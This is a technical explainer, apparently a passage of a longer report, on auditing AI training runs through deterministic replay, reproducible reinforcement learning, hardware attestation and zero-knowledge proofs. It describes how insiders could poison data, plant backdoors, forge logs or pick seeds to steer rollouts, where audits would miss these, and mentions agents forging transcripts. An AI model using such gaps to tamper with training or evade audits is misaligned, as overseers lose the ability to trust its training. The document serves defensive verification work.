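The final weights are verified only if somebody checks every step. If an insider altered the weights between steps 40,000 and 40,001, only an auditor who replayed step 40,001 from the genuine weights would find the change. Auditors who checked ten of the 810 blocks at random would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of catching it.

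Donaghy and colleagues compare the audit to open-source software, where different users check different parts of a program. But they don't propose a way to assign steps to auditors or make sure every step is checked. If volunteers picked blocks at random, they would need about 5,900 block audits on average to cover all 810, seven times the work of replaying the run once. A public list of unclaimed blocks would avoid most of the duplication.

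A volunteer auditor could also report a match without running anything, because the correct hashes are public. An organiser could make this harder by giving each auditor a random number and asking for a hash of that number joined to the weights from a step between two checkpoints. The auditor could not copy this hash from the published ones, and a second auditor who had replayed the same block could check it. If the two disagreed, Verde could find the operation where their calculations diverged.

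When there are too few volunteers to check every step, starting with the steps that look suspicious can miss some kinds of tampering. Xia and colleagues tested this approach by ranking steps according to sudden changes in the loss and the size of the weight updates. They quadrupled the learning rate at five steps in each of three runs of a seven-billion-parameter model, and skipped the weight update at five steps in each of three more. The top 15 per cent of the ranking included nine of the 15 steps with the wrong learning rate but only one of the 15 skipped updates.

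In audits of a smaller model, the ranking changed the time needed for a 90 per cent chance of selecting an altered step. It reduced that time by 49 or 67 per cent when the learning rate had been altered, but increased it by 38 per cent when updates had been skipped. A few poisoned examples spread over many batches would probably resemble the skipped updates, since they might not noticeably change the loss or the update size.

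Nobody outside Gensyn appears to have published an audit of Open-1B by early December 2026, although volunteers may have recorded some checks in the company's audit app. In mid-November, Gensyn's homepage listed neither the model nor an audit among recent news and research. Xia and colleagues cite Open-1B but audited only their own runs.

The Gensyn team replayed parts of the run during training. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, and each time the team restarted from a checkpoint, it compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the previous segment. These comparisons are good evidence that the cluster's calculations were repeatable, but they don't test the cross-hardware audit, and the team was checking its own run.

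### Trusting RepOps

Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, although they released the training code. REE is Gensyn's software for running finished models with RepOps kernels. Similarly, its scripts are open source, but some other components are proprietary and come from Gensyn's servers under a licence.

An auditor who cannot read the source code of RepOps has to trust it, because a replay would reproduce any malicious change that an insider at Gensyn had made to the library. "Fully auditable" is therefore a better description of the data and the sequence of operations than of the code that carries them out.

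Support for several kinds of hardware makes tampering a little harder to hide, because the insider would have to make the same change in every version. If only the NVIDIA version were altered, an audit on an ordinary processor would reveal the difference. An auditor could also repeat some steps with independent software that followed the same int8 recipe. Rounding would make the results differ slightly, but a much larger difference would need an explanation.

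It would be better if another group wrote its own version of RepOps and got the same bits. That group would need an exact specification of every operation, including the order of each sum, because the paper gives only general rules.

Software updates are a more ordinary problem. A change to one of REE's kernels altered its output slightly, and Gensyn warns that the current version may fail to verify some older results. Auditors of Open-1B will similarly always need a version of RepOps that produces the same bits as the original. If Gensyn withdrew it, outsiders might no longer be able to reproduce the published hashes.

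### From pretraining to post-training

Open-1B is only a base model, and an insider could still poison it during instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Replay would be easier to extend to instruction tuning than to reinforcement learning. The instruction examples are usually on a fixed list before training starts, so the same method could put them in a reproducible order. The replay would start from the audited base checkpoint, and each later stage would start from weights that match the final hash of the previous stage. Companies seldom publish their instruction data, so they would have to show it to an auditor privately instead of relying on the public to replay the run.

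Xia and colleagues tested replay on models larger than Open-1B. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters using LoRA, then replayed 2,100 steps on matching hardware. Every replayed step matched the original bit for bit. Because LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, the checkpoints are small enough to save often.

In another test, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five, and planted two false log entries and one skipped update. After the records were final, an auditing program chose ten steps at random. It caught one of the false entries after replaying 34 steps, which took 145 seconds, while the original training took 363. The audit stopped there, so it did not reach the skipped update.

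Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the auditor has to regenerate the rollouts as well as repeat the training on them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a model's answers can vary between runs even when the software always picks the most probable token. If one token differs, the rest of the rollout may change, along with its score and every later update to the weights.

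RepOps can make generation repeatable, but it cannot make a website or another outside tool return the same result twice. Gensyn tells developers who use REE with such tools to record the exact results and feed them back during a replay. The auditor then has to check whether the recordings are genuine.

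## Deterministic reinforcement learning: DeepSeek-V4, slime and UniMatch

In reinforcement learning, a rounding error can change the training examples as well as the weights. If two tokens are almost equally likely at some point in an answer, a difference in the last bit can change which one the software picks.

The change can also affect training on answers that were the same in both runs. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, has the model answer each question several times and compares each score with the group's average. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1, the average is 0.25. In the method's simplest form, training pushes the model towards the correct answer with a strength of 0.75 and away from each wrong answer with a strength of 0.25. If one different token makes a second answer correct, the average rises to 0.5 and all four strengths become 0.5. The update produces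 different weights, which the model uses to generate its next answers.

### What the log needs

To replay such a run, an auditor needs much more than the list of approved tasks.

| Entry in the log | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Prompts in order, including any date in the template | A different prompt can produce a different answer |
| Every sampled token | It shows where a regenerated rollout first differs |
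| Random seeds and sampling settings | The same probabilities can otherwise yield different tokens |
| The version of the weights behind each rollout, including any compressed copy | The weights change at every update |
| Responses from tools and simulated environments | The model's next tokens depend on them |
| The score of each rollout | It separates errors in grading from errors in training |
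| The grader's weights, instructions and seed | A different grader can give a different score |
| Rollouts that the system discarded | An insider could influence the model by choosing which answers to drop |
| Code, software versions and the arrangement of GPUs | They affect the order of addition, and so the rounding |

### Repeating the updates or the whole run

The auditor could accept the logged rollouts and scores and repeat only the weight updates. This is like replaying instruction tuning, because the data is fixed. A fuller replay also regenerates the rollouts with the logged seeds and regrades them with the approved grader.

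| What the insider did | Repeating only the updates | Regenerating rollouts and scores too |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on an extra batch and left it out of the log | Detects it | Detects it |
| Replaced the text of some rollouts and logged the new text | Misses it | Detects it |
| Raised some scores and logged the raised scores | Misses it | Detects it |
| Used an altered grader but logged the approved version | Misses it | Detects it if the scores changed |
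| Altered a tool's response and logged the altered response | Misses it | Misses it unless the auditor runs the tool again |

Repeating the updates requires deterministic training. Regenerating the rollouts also requires the model to produce the same output every time, which ordinary software doesn't ensure.

### Why an answer depends on other people's requests

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The software was set to pick the most probable token every time, but the model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

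The variation during generation comes from the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, whose size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is small, a kernel may split each sum among more processor cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The researchers found that a common explanation, that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, is not the cause during generation. Repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times gave the same bits every time.

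A batch-invariant kernel produces the same output for a request, bit for bit, whatever else is in the batch. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, was the hardest to make batch-invariant. With 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might split the sum into four parts of 250 for one batch and two parts of 500 for another. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the parts instead of their number, so this sum is always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

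With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, about 60 per cent longer than the standard software took. The researchers had made little effort to optimise the deterministic version.

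### Recipes for repeating a run

Within weeks, open-source developers had combined repeatable generation with repeatable training. slime is a framework for reinforcement learning that generates rollouts with one program, SGLang, and trains on them with another, Megatron. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the recipe:

1. Turn on SGLang's batch-invariant kernels.
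2. Give each request a seed for its random choices.
3. Turn on Megatron's deterministic mode.
4. Replace version 3 of FlashAttention, a fast attention kernel, with version 2, so that the backward pass is deterministic.
5. Fix the method that the GPUs use to combine their results.
6. Have PyTorch stop with an error if an operation has no deterministic version.

The seeds are necessary because reinforcement learning needs varied answers, so the software can't always pick the most probable token. SGLang adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, and the seed produces noise of 0.1, 0.9 and −0.4. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and −0.1, so the software picks the second token. Anyone with the same scores and seed will get the same result.

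LMSYS reports that two separate runs on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, produced identical training curves. Deterministic generation was 34 per cent slower on average and at the time didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The script in slime's *Reproducibility* guide trains a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. vime's *Reproducibility* guide gives nearly the same recipe for the same model, but generates the rollouts with vLLM, another widely used program. The vLLM community built vime partly on slime, according to vLLM's *Announcing vime* (2026).

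Identical curves are weaker evidence than identical weights, because weights can diverge several steps before the printed loss does. This happened in Chang, Kuo and colleagues' pretraining runs. An auditor would want the hashes of both runs' final weights to match.

The grader also has to be repeatable. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, describes a deterministic mode for verl, another training framework. When the grader is a model, verl makes it score one rollout at a time, because vLLM's scoring function isn't batch-invariant. The deterministic mode usually slows training by 10 to 30 per cent without a model grader, and can slow it much more with one. The example test covers five steps with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a grader about twice that size.

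Unlike slime's recipe, verl's deterministic mode only gives a warning and continues when an operation has no deterministic version. A run meant to support an audit should stop instead.

### DeepSeek-V4 and its logs

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its open-weight models, describes deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for pretraining, post-training and generation. The larger model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Its total parameter count is 200 times that of the Qwen3 model in slime's test.

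DeepSeek wrote two attention kernels for generation. One assigns each sequence to a single processor core, which is efficient when there are enough sequences to keep all the cores busy. The other spreads a sequence over several cores when some would otherwise be idle, but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. During training, each core keeps its own total of the gradients instead of adding to a shared one, and the software combines the totals in a fixed order. DeepSeek calls the loss of speed minimal. It says the kernels are useful for debugging, studying instability and consistent post-training, but doesn't report a repeated run showing that they produce the same final weights.

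DeepSeek also keeps records that an auditor could use. Its rollout system saves every token as soon as the model generates it, so that it can resume after an interruption. Restarting interrupted answers from the beginning would favour short ones. If each 1,000 tokens carried a 10 per cent risk of interruption, a 1,000-token answer would finish without interruption 90 per cent of the time, but a 10,000-token answer only 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The model would train on too many short answers and learn to give them. DeepSeek notes that restarting with the same seed would also avoid this bias if generation were deterministic, but would waste computation.

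DeepSeek logs every command and its result in each agent's sandbox, the isolated computer where the agent works. It can replay any past session from this log. The sandbox platform keeps the log, so an agent should find it harder to forge than the transcripts METR examined.

An auditor must also check the graders and teacher models. On tasks without an easily checked answer, the model in training also grades the answers, and DeepSeek trains it to grade better, so the grader changes during training. In the last stage, the model generates answers and learns to match the probabilities that more than ten specialist teacher models assign to each token. Each teacher had its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an auditor who replays only the last stage has to trust all of their checkpoints.

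### The same probability from two programs

Reinforcement learning usually calculates each token's probability twice. The rollout engine, such as vLLM, calculates it to choose the token, and the trainer, such as Megatron, calculates it again to work out the update. Both use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and usually get slightly different results. Researchers call this difference training-inference mismatch.

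Eliminating the mismatch doesn't make a run repeatable. The two programs could match each other throughout two runs that still ended with different weights. A run could also be repeatable with a mismatch, as long as the mismatch was the same each time.

vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports matching probabilities during training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The developers checked every kernel in vLLM and in the trainer, TorchTitan, to make the results identical. Training took 2.4 times as long. They did not report repeating the run to compare the weights.

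The mismatch can harm training even though each difference is small. Suppose the rollout engine gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the trainer gives both 0.5. The engine will pick the first token more often, and the trainer considers that token less likely than the engine does. The average difference in log-probability is

0.6 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.02

When the engine's probabilities differ from the trainer's, the expected difference in log-probability (trainer minus engine) for a token the engine samples is always negative, so the mismatch accumulates over a long answer instead of cancelling out. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) found that a token's typical mismatch was 65 to 96 per cent as large as the change in its log-probability from one training step.

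They also tested how far the smallest possible error spreads by changing one number in the model's calculation for one token by a single rounding unit. This shifted the probabilities of later tokens by 69 to 91 per cent of the normal difference between the rollout engine and the trainer. Making the two programs nearly identical therefore removes little of the mismatch.

### How UniMatch makes the order irrelevant

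Most earlier systems made the rollout engine and the trainer add numbers in the same order. Batch-invariant kernels alone don't guarantee this, because the order can also change with the number of GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) solved that problem in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* by arranging each sum as the same binary tree however many GPUs share it. But a rollout engine generates one token at a time, while a trainer processes whole answers, so the fastest way to divide the work differs between them. Using the same order therefore makes at least one of them less efficient.

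Zhu and colleagues' system, UniMatch, lets each program divide the work in its own way. It uses two methods to avoid sums whose results depend on the order of addition.

One of UniMatch's techniques is to keep each sum on a single GPU. To calculate a + b + c + d, ordinary software might have one GPU add a and b and another add c and d, then combine the two partial sums. UniMatch has one GPU calculate the whole sum while the other calculates a different output. The GPUs then only have to put the finished outputs side by side, which involves no rounding. This requires more communication, but UniMatch sends finished pieces while the GPUs calculate the next ones.

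UniMatch converts the terms of a sum to whole numbers when it can't keep the sum on one GPU. With three significant digits, 10.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 can come to 10.0 or 10.1, depending on the order of addition. Multiplying every term by 100 gives 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4, which is 1,012 in any order.

All the GPUs have to use the same multiplier, even though none has access to all the terms. For attention, UniMatch divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and bases the scale on the largest score in the current token's block. Both the rollout engine and the trainer can calculate this score. If a value elsewhere is too large for the scale, UniMatch adds it to a separate total with a coarser scale. This happened in less than half a per cent of cases.

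### Step times and the 300-step experiment

Zhu and colleagues tested UniMatch on 64 GPUs with two models, one of 30 billion parameters and one of 35 billion. A training step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with unmodified software. The trainer's peak memory use rose by 21 to 34 per cent in one long step.

VeXact, an earlier system from ByteDance that uses an agreed order, took 7.3 to 10.9 times as long as unmodified software in the same tests. In the worst case, a cluster does only 9 per cent as much training in a given period. Much of the slowdown arises because VeXact's rollout engine doesn't support the usual ways of splitting one model among several GPUs.

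The researchers then trained the 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 300 steps, each using 512 problems with 16 answers per problem. The rollout engine and the trainer gave identical probabilities for all 16.6 billion answer tokens with UniMatch, but differed on 88 per cent of tokens with unmodified software.

| Setup | Accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, at step 300 | Extra time per step |
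|---|---|---|
| Unmodified software | 2.2% | None |
| With one standard correction for the mismatch | 4.0% | 15–21% |
| With several corrections, added at step 200 | 35.8% | 35–47% |
| UniMatch | 36.7% | Up to 4% |

The unmodified run reached 34.3 per cent before it collapsed soon after step 220. The standard correction delayed the collapse by only 20 steps. Each setup ran once, so the small gap between UniMatch and the combined corrections could be chance, but the collapse fits other evidence. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a report from the AI company Fireworks that one of its runs collapsed around step 20, while a run with identical bits stayed stable. At Thinking Machines Lab, an uncorrected run also collapsed, while one with identical bits did not.

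A second UniMatch run might not produce the same weights, because Zhu and colleagues guarantee identical bits only for the probabilities, not for the whole update. For the backward pass through attention, they kept FlashAttention-3, the version that slime's users have to remove, and the result can change with how the GPUs divide long texts. A sensible next test would be to combine UniMatch with a deterministic backward pass and compare the weights from two complete runs.

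### Regenerating rollouts from their seeds

*DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rollouts can be repeated separately from the training run. The system it describes, Detent, fixes in advance the settings that software would otherwise choose based on batch size. The researchers generated 512 answers from recorded seeds, using three models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. When they regenerated the answers with different batches, every one matched bit for bit. Detent generated 8 to 16 per cent fewer tokens per second than the standard software.

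They also found that seeded answers in SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method. The answers did not change when every request used the same method.

| System | Same bits from rollout engine and trainer | Same results when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Yes, 8B model | Identical answers, 235B model |
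| slime, as tested by LMSYS | Not the aim of the test | Identical curves from two training runs, 8B model |
| verl, as described by Hu and colleagues | Not the aim | Test compares reward curves from two training runs, 0.5B model |
| vLLM with TorchTitan | Yes, 1.7B model | No repeated run reported |
| DeepSeek-V4 | A design goal, up to 1.6T | A design goal, but no repeated run presented |
| UniMatch | Yes, 30B model for 300 steps | Main experiment ran once |
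| Detent | Yes, 8B model for 100 steps | Identical rollouts, up to 70B |

Most of these teams wanted to find bugs or keep training stable, and none of the training systems defends against a dishonest employee. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging, and Hu and colleagues advise users to leave theirs off in production. Someone with access to the settings could turn either mode off. An audit would also need signed logs, with their hashes kept outside the training team's control. But even companies with no interest in audits have a reason to adopt much of the necessary engineering, because it helps keep training stable.

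### Checking a rollout without generating it again

Generating an answer is slow because the model has to run once for each new token. An auditor already has the finished answer, so they can calculate the probabilities of all its tokens in one pass. Xin and colleagues did this for their 512 rollouts, and the probabilities matched those from generation bit for bit.

Their result suggests a quicker audit. At each position, the auditor takes the model's scores given the logged tokens so far, adds the noise from the seed, and checks whether the next logged token has the highest total. If every token passes, the whole answer is what the model would have generated. Text written and inserted by an insider would almost certainly fail within a few words.

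Comparing the probabilities alone would not be enough, because an insider could run the planted text through the model and log its true probabilities. Reviewers could not rely on reading the rollouts either, since even the 300-step UniMatch experiment produced 16.6 billion tokens.

The insider must not be able to choose the seeds. By trying 1,000 seeds for a question, they might find an answer that praises a certain company, and it would pass the check because the model really generated it. To prevent this, the company training the model could commit to one secret number before the run and calculate every seed from that number, the training step, the question and the answer's position in its group.

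The auditor would also need the same type of GPU, software and settings. Detent's results match only when all three are the same, and UniMatch requires GPUs that give the same result for each instruction.

### Asynchronous training and live tools

In vLLM's TorchTitan experiment, generation and training alternated on a single machine, which the developers say is uncommon in large runs. In asynchronous training, some machines generate rollouts while others update the weights. A 9,000-token rollout might begin with version 41 of the weights and switch to version 42 after 4,000 tokens. A slower network might have delayed the switch to token 4,300, and the rest of the answer might have been different.

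A log can record when the switch happens, which the seed doesn't determine. The log should also show whether the software kept its stored calculations from version 41 or repeated them with version 42, and which rollouts went into each update. The auditor can then follow the same sequence without reproducing the original delays.

Following the log doesn't test whether anyone caused the delays deliberately. An insider could hold back or discard rollouts they didn't want the model to learn from. DeepSeek's problem with short answers shows that losing some rollouts can change a model's behaviour even if every remaining token is genuine. The company therefore needs to log each rollout when it starts, and the auditor needs to check every discarded rollout against a rule fixed before the run began.

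Hu and colleagues say verl can't exactly reproduce rollouts in which the model uses tools over several turns. The tools take different amounts of time in each run, so requests reach the rollout engine in a different order. Some of this variation may be avoidable. In verl, a request's seed depends on which copy of the model receives it. If the seed depended on the question and the turn instead, and the kernels were fully batch-invariant, the order of arrival should not affect the generated tokens.

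A tool's response can still change between runs. A program that takes 29 seconds in one run and 31 in another will meet a 30-second limit only once. The auditor can often rerun such a program in a copy of the original sandbox, using the logged time to decide whether it met the limit. A live website may have changed or disappeared, so the auditor may have only the recorded response. The company could make these recordings on a separate machine that neither the agents nor the training staff can access. The auditor could then verify the tokens the model generated, but would have to trust that machine's record of what the website returned.

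## Evidence without a rerun: hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor has more reason to trust a recording machine if a chip inside it signs a statement, called an attestation, of what software the machine loaded. The same kind of chip can also attest to a training run, so that an auditor learns which code and data produced a model without repeating the run.

### AICert: from code and data to weights

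The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, built a prototype called AICert with the startup Mithril Security. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how AICert fine-tunes a model and issues a signed record of what went into it. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that most servers have.

A TPM contains registers that software cannot overwrite. Software can only give the chip a new hash. The chip then hashes the register's old value together with the new hash and stores the result. When the machine starts, the firmware hashes the boot loader before running it, the boot loader does the same for the operating system, and so on. AICert then adds the training code, the data and the finished weights. With the toy hash from earlier sections (multiply by 31, add the next number, keep the remainder after division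 by 997), a register might change like this:

| What the machine hashes | Hash | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 134 | 134 |
| Boot loader | 502 | 668 |
| System files | 77 | 845 |
| Training code and settings | 640 | 913 |
| Dataset | 250 | 637 |
| Finished weights | 412 | 219 |

If an insider had installed a boot loader with the hash 503, the register would have ended at 518. The altered boot loader could not have kept its hash out of the register, because the firmware recorded the hash before running it. With a real hash function, it also could not have found a later entry that would bring the register back to 219.

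The TPM signs the final value with a private key that stays inside the chip. The auditor checks the signature, recomputes that value from the list of hashes, and compares each hash with the approved one. The run doesn't have to be deterministic, because the auditor never compares two sets of weights.

This would catch the insider in the earlier example whose altered training program read 300 unlisted examples and then wrote a false lineage record. The altered program's hash would differ from the approved program's.

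Aguirre and Millet suggest that an auditor could use AICert to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they say it doesn't yet detect poisoned data. The prototype works only for fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no third party has audited it. It relies on a virtual TPM, software that imitates the chip, so the auditor has to trust the cloud provider as well.

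A TPM also records software only as it loads, so an administrator could later change the training program in memory without altering the register. Preventing this requires a trusted execution environment, or enclave, like the one Atlas uses.

### Modelwrap: from weights to the user

Tinfoil, a company that serves models from enclaves, has the opposite problem, because its users want to know which weights are answering them. An enclave's attestation covers what it loaded at start-up, but the weights come from a disk afterwards. In *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*, Tinfoil (2026) describes its solution, Modelwrap:

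1. Modelwrap packages the model's files as a read-only disk image and divides the image into blocks of four kilobytes.
2. It hashes the blocks and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree with a single root, which Tinfoil publishes.
3. Tinfoil puts the root into the start-up instructions of the enclave's operating system. The attestation covers these instructions, so it covers the root too.
4. Whenever the serving program reads a block, a standard part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block and checks it against the root. If the block is wrong, the program gets an error instead of the data.
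5. The user's software checks the attestation and compares its root with the published one.

The release system described earlier hashes a file only once, before deployment, so someone could change the file afterward. Modelwrap closes this gap by checking every read. An insider who changed the weights on the disk would cause a read error, and one who also changed the root would produce a different attestation. The user's software has to refuse attestations with an unknown root, or an insider who changed both would succeed.

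Anyone can download a public model, run Modelwrap and get the same root. With a private model, users can check only whether the root has changed. An auditor with access to the weights would have to confirm that the root belongs to the approved checkpoint.

Modelwrap adds little overhead. Each 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte hash, which adds about 0.8 per cent to storage. Packaging Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80 per cent longer, but once the weights are in the GPUs' memory the model runs at full speed.

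AICert covers the steps from code and data to finished weights, and Modelwrap covers the steps from finished weights to the user. If an auditor connects the two, nobody has to trust a person's word in between. The two hashes will not match, because Modelwrap's root hash covers a disk image with its own layout. The auditor would have to use Modelwrap to package the files whose hash AICert signed, then compare the new root hash with the published one. If the company compresses the weights before serving them, the auditor has to check that step too.

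### Confidential GPUs and the network between servers

AICert's designers planned to move to GPUs with their own enclaves, and NVIDIA now sells such GPUs. *PAL\*M*, by Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), uses an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 to attest to pretraining, fine-tuning and other operations. It added less than 11 per cent to the time that common operations took.

PAL\*M has to handle datasets too large for the enclave's memory. If the program hashed the whole dataset first and read examples from the disk later, someone could change the disk in between. PAL\*M therefore hashes each example as the program reads it. Because training usually reads examples in random order, it combines the hashes in a way that ignores order, much as a sum is the same whichever number comes first. The result shows which examples the program used but not their order, so an auditor who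 wanted to replay the run would need a separate record of the order.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the protection's effect on performance at a larger scale by training models with confidential mode on and off on a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

| Model | Step time, mode off | Step time, mode on | Increase |
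|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

The GPUs calculate as fast as before. The extra time comes from encrypting the data they exchange. Serving a model involves less of this traffic, and the slowdown was 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software, but could be 30 to 40 per cent with unmodified software.

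All of these figures are for a single server. Large training runs use many, and their GPUs normally send data to the network without going through the main processor. Confidential mode blocks this direct route, so data has to go from the GPU to its processor, across the network to another processor, and then to the other GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, but on their machine the encrypted path between processor and GPU carried about 10 gigabytes a second, while a 400-gigabit network link can carry 50. They expect a new standard called TDISP, which lets a processor admit both GPUs and network cards to an enclave, to restore the direct route, but their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support. In 2026, a laboratory could attest to fine-tuning on one server with a known overhead, but the overhead for a frontier run remained unknown.

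Confidential mode can also interfere with replay. It disables the precise timers that some software uses to pick the fastest kernel, and it blocks a communication feature that some kernels need. A rerun outside that mode might therefore use different kernels and round differently. A company that wants both kinds of evidence should fix its kernels in advance.

### What the auditor has to trust

To rely on an attestation, the auditor has to trust Intel and NVIDIA to have designed the chips properly and to protect the signing keys, because anyone who extracted a key could attest to training that never happened. The firmware also has to be sound, so the auditor should reject versions with known flaws.

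Physical security matters more to a laboratory worried about its own employees than to most customers of confidential computing. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that nobody taps the wires between the processor and its memory or physically swaps a GPU, and they leave timing and other side-channel leaks to separate defences. A company renting computers may reasonably assume that a cloud provider's staff won't open the servers, but the laboratory may have given some of the employees it worries about access to the server room.

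The auditor also has to trust the measured code, since the chip will sign the hash of any program, good or bad. A training program that accepts commands over the network could have an approved hash and still do whatever an insider told it to. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype that issues signed records of training runs but doesn't use enclaves yet, handles this by letting users supply data and settings but not code. The restriction would suit routine fine-tuning better than research, where people change the code every day.

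Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang object that a few companies control the chips. This is a serious problem for treaties between rival states, but less so for a laboratory that wants to catch a dishonest employee, because the laboratory already depends on NVIDIA's chips to calculate correctly.

### Proving a computation without showing it

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor would not have to trust the chip maker. The company commits to its data, its starting weights and its final weights. It then produces a short proof that running the stated training algorithm on that data, from those starting weights, produces the final weights. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the data or the weights. If the statement is false, nobody with realistic computing power can produce a proof that passes.

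Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a company claims that

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50)

where a semicolon separates the rows of each matrix. The auditor picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies the second matrix by them, which gives 17 and 23. Multiplying the first matrix by those gives 63 and 143. Multiplying the claimed answer by 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143, so the claim passes. If the last entry had been 51 instead of 50, the auditor would have got 145.

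For two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each, ordinary multiplication takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers, while this check takes three million. The company has to commit to its answer before it learns the random numbers. If it had known them, it could have changed 43 to 45 and 50 to 49 and still passed the check, because 45 + 2 × 49 is also 143.

Proof systems for neural networks use related tests. One of them, the sumcheck protocol, reduces checking a sum of about a billion terms to 30 short rounds of questions and answers. The systems also use cryptographic commitments to hide the numbers, so the auditor learns only whether the answers are consistent.

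A zero-knowledge proof is quick to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the company has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation and repeat the work in a kind of whole-number arithmetic that GPUs don't handle efficiently. For one small fine-tuning step on a seven-billion-parameter model, the software allocates 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on one GPU only because it processes the layers one at a time.

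### From Kaizen to language models

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) presented Kaizen, an early system of this kind, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. Proving one step took 22 minutes. The proof was 1.36 megabytes, and checking it took about a tenth of a second.

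Each Kaizen proof also confirms the proof of the previous step, so the last one covers the whole run. The proof for a 10,000-step run would be no larger than the proof for a one-step run, but at 22 minutes per step it would take five months to produce.

The next advance was proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which updates far fewer weights. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one GPU to prove single LoRA steps on language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof took two to four minutes, plus three to nine minutes for the commitments, and the auditor could check it in under four seconds. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving alone takes about 1,000 times as long as running the step.

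Each of those steps used one training example. At the rate for the slowest 13-billion-parameter model, one GPU would need five to fifteen months to prove a pass through the 50,000 examples in the earlier fine-tuning case, depending on how much of the commitment work it could reuse.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) is closer to what a company would need against insiders. Its proofs cover both the arithmetic and a policy on which data the company may use. The proof would fail if someone used an unapproved example, skipped or reordered an update, or changed a setting. According to Xia and colleagues, a step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove on two to four GPUs, and the system can combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. The paper does not report the model's size, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement this is over zkLoRA.

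Both systems replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers on a fixed scale. If a company trains a model in the usual way and then generates a proof for a whole-number version of the run, the two sets of weights will differ slightly. The auditor would then have to tolerate small differences, which an insider could exploit, as in Proof-of-Learning. To avoid this, the company has to deploy the weights that the proof covers.

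*zkLLMPoT*, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), avoids the cost by instead proving how well a finished checkpoint performs on text that the auditor chose after the company had committed to the weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the parts of the calculation that the researchers tested took 131 seconds to prove. The proof stops a company from serving a different model to its examiners or exaggerating its score. It does not help much against a hidden backdoor, because a backdoored checkpoint would get the same score as a clean one unless the auditor's text happened to include the trigger.

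Proofs that a model produced a particular answer are further ahead than proofs of training. Xia and colleagues list an older system that needed about 0.39 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model and a company's 2026 result of 0.019 seconds per token for a 31-billion-parameter one, but warn that the conditions differ too much for a direct comparison. *Sable* (2026) defines an exact whole-number version of a language model and proves its outputs bit for bit, with models of up to 32 billion parameters running on one GPU. It also covers the random choice of each token, which uses a seed that depends on a number the user supplies. Similar proofs could show that rollouts came from the committed checkpoint, even while proofs of the training updates remain too slow.

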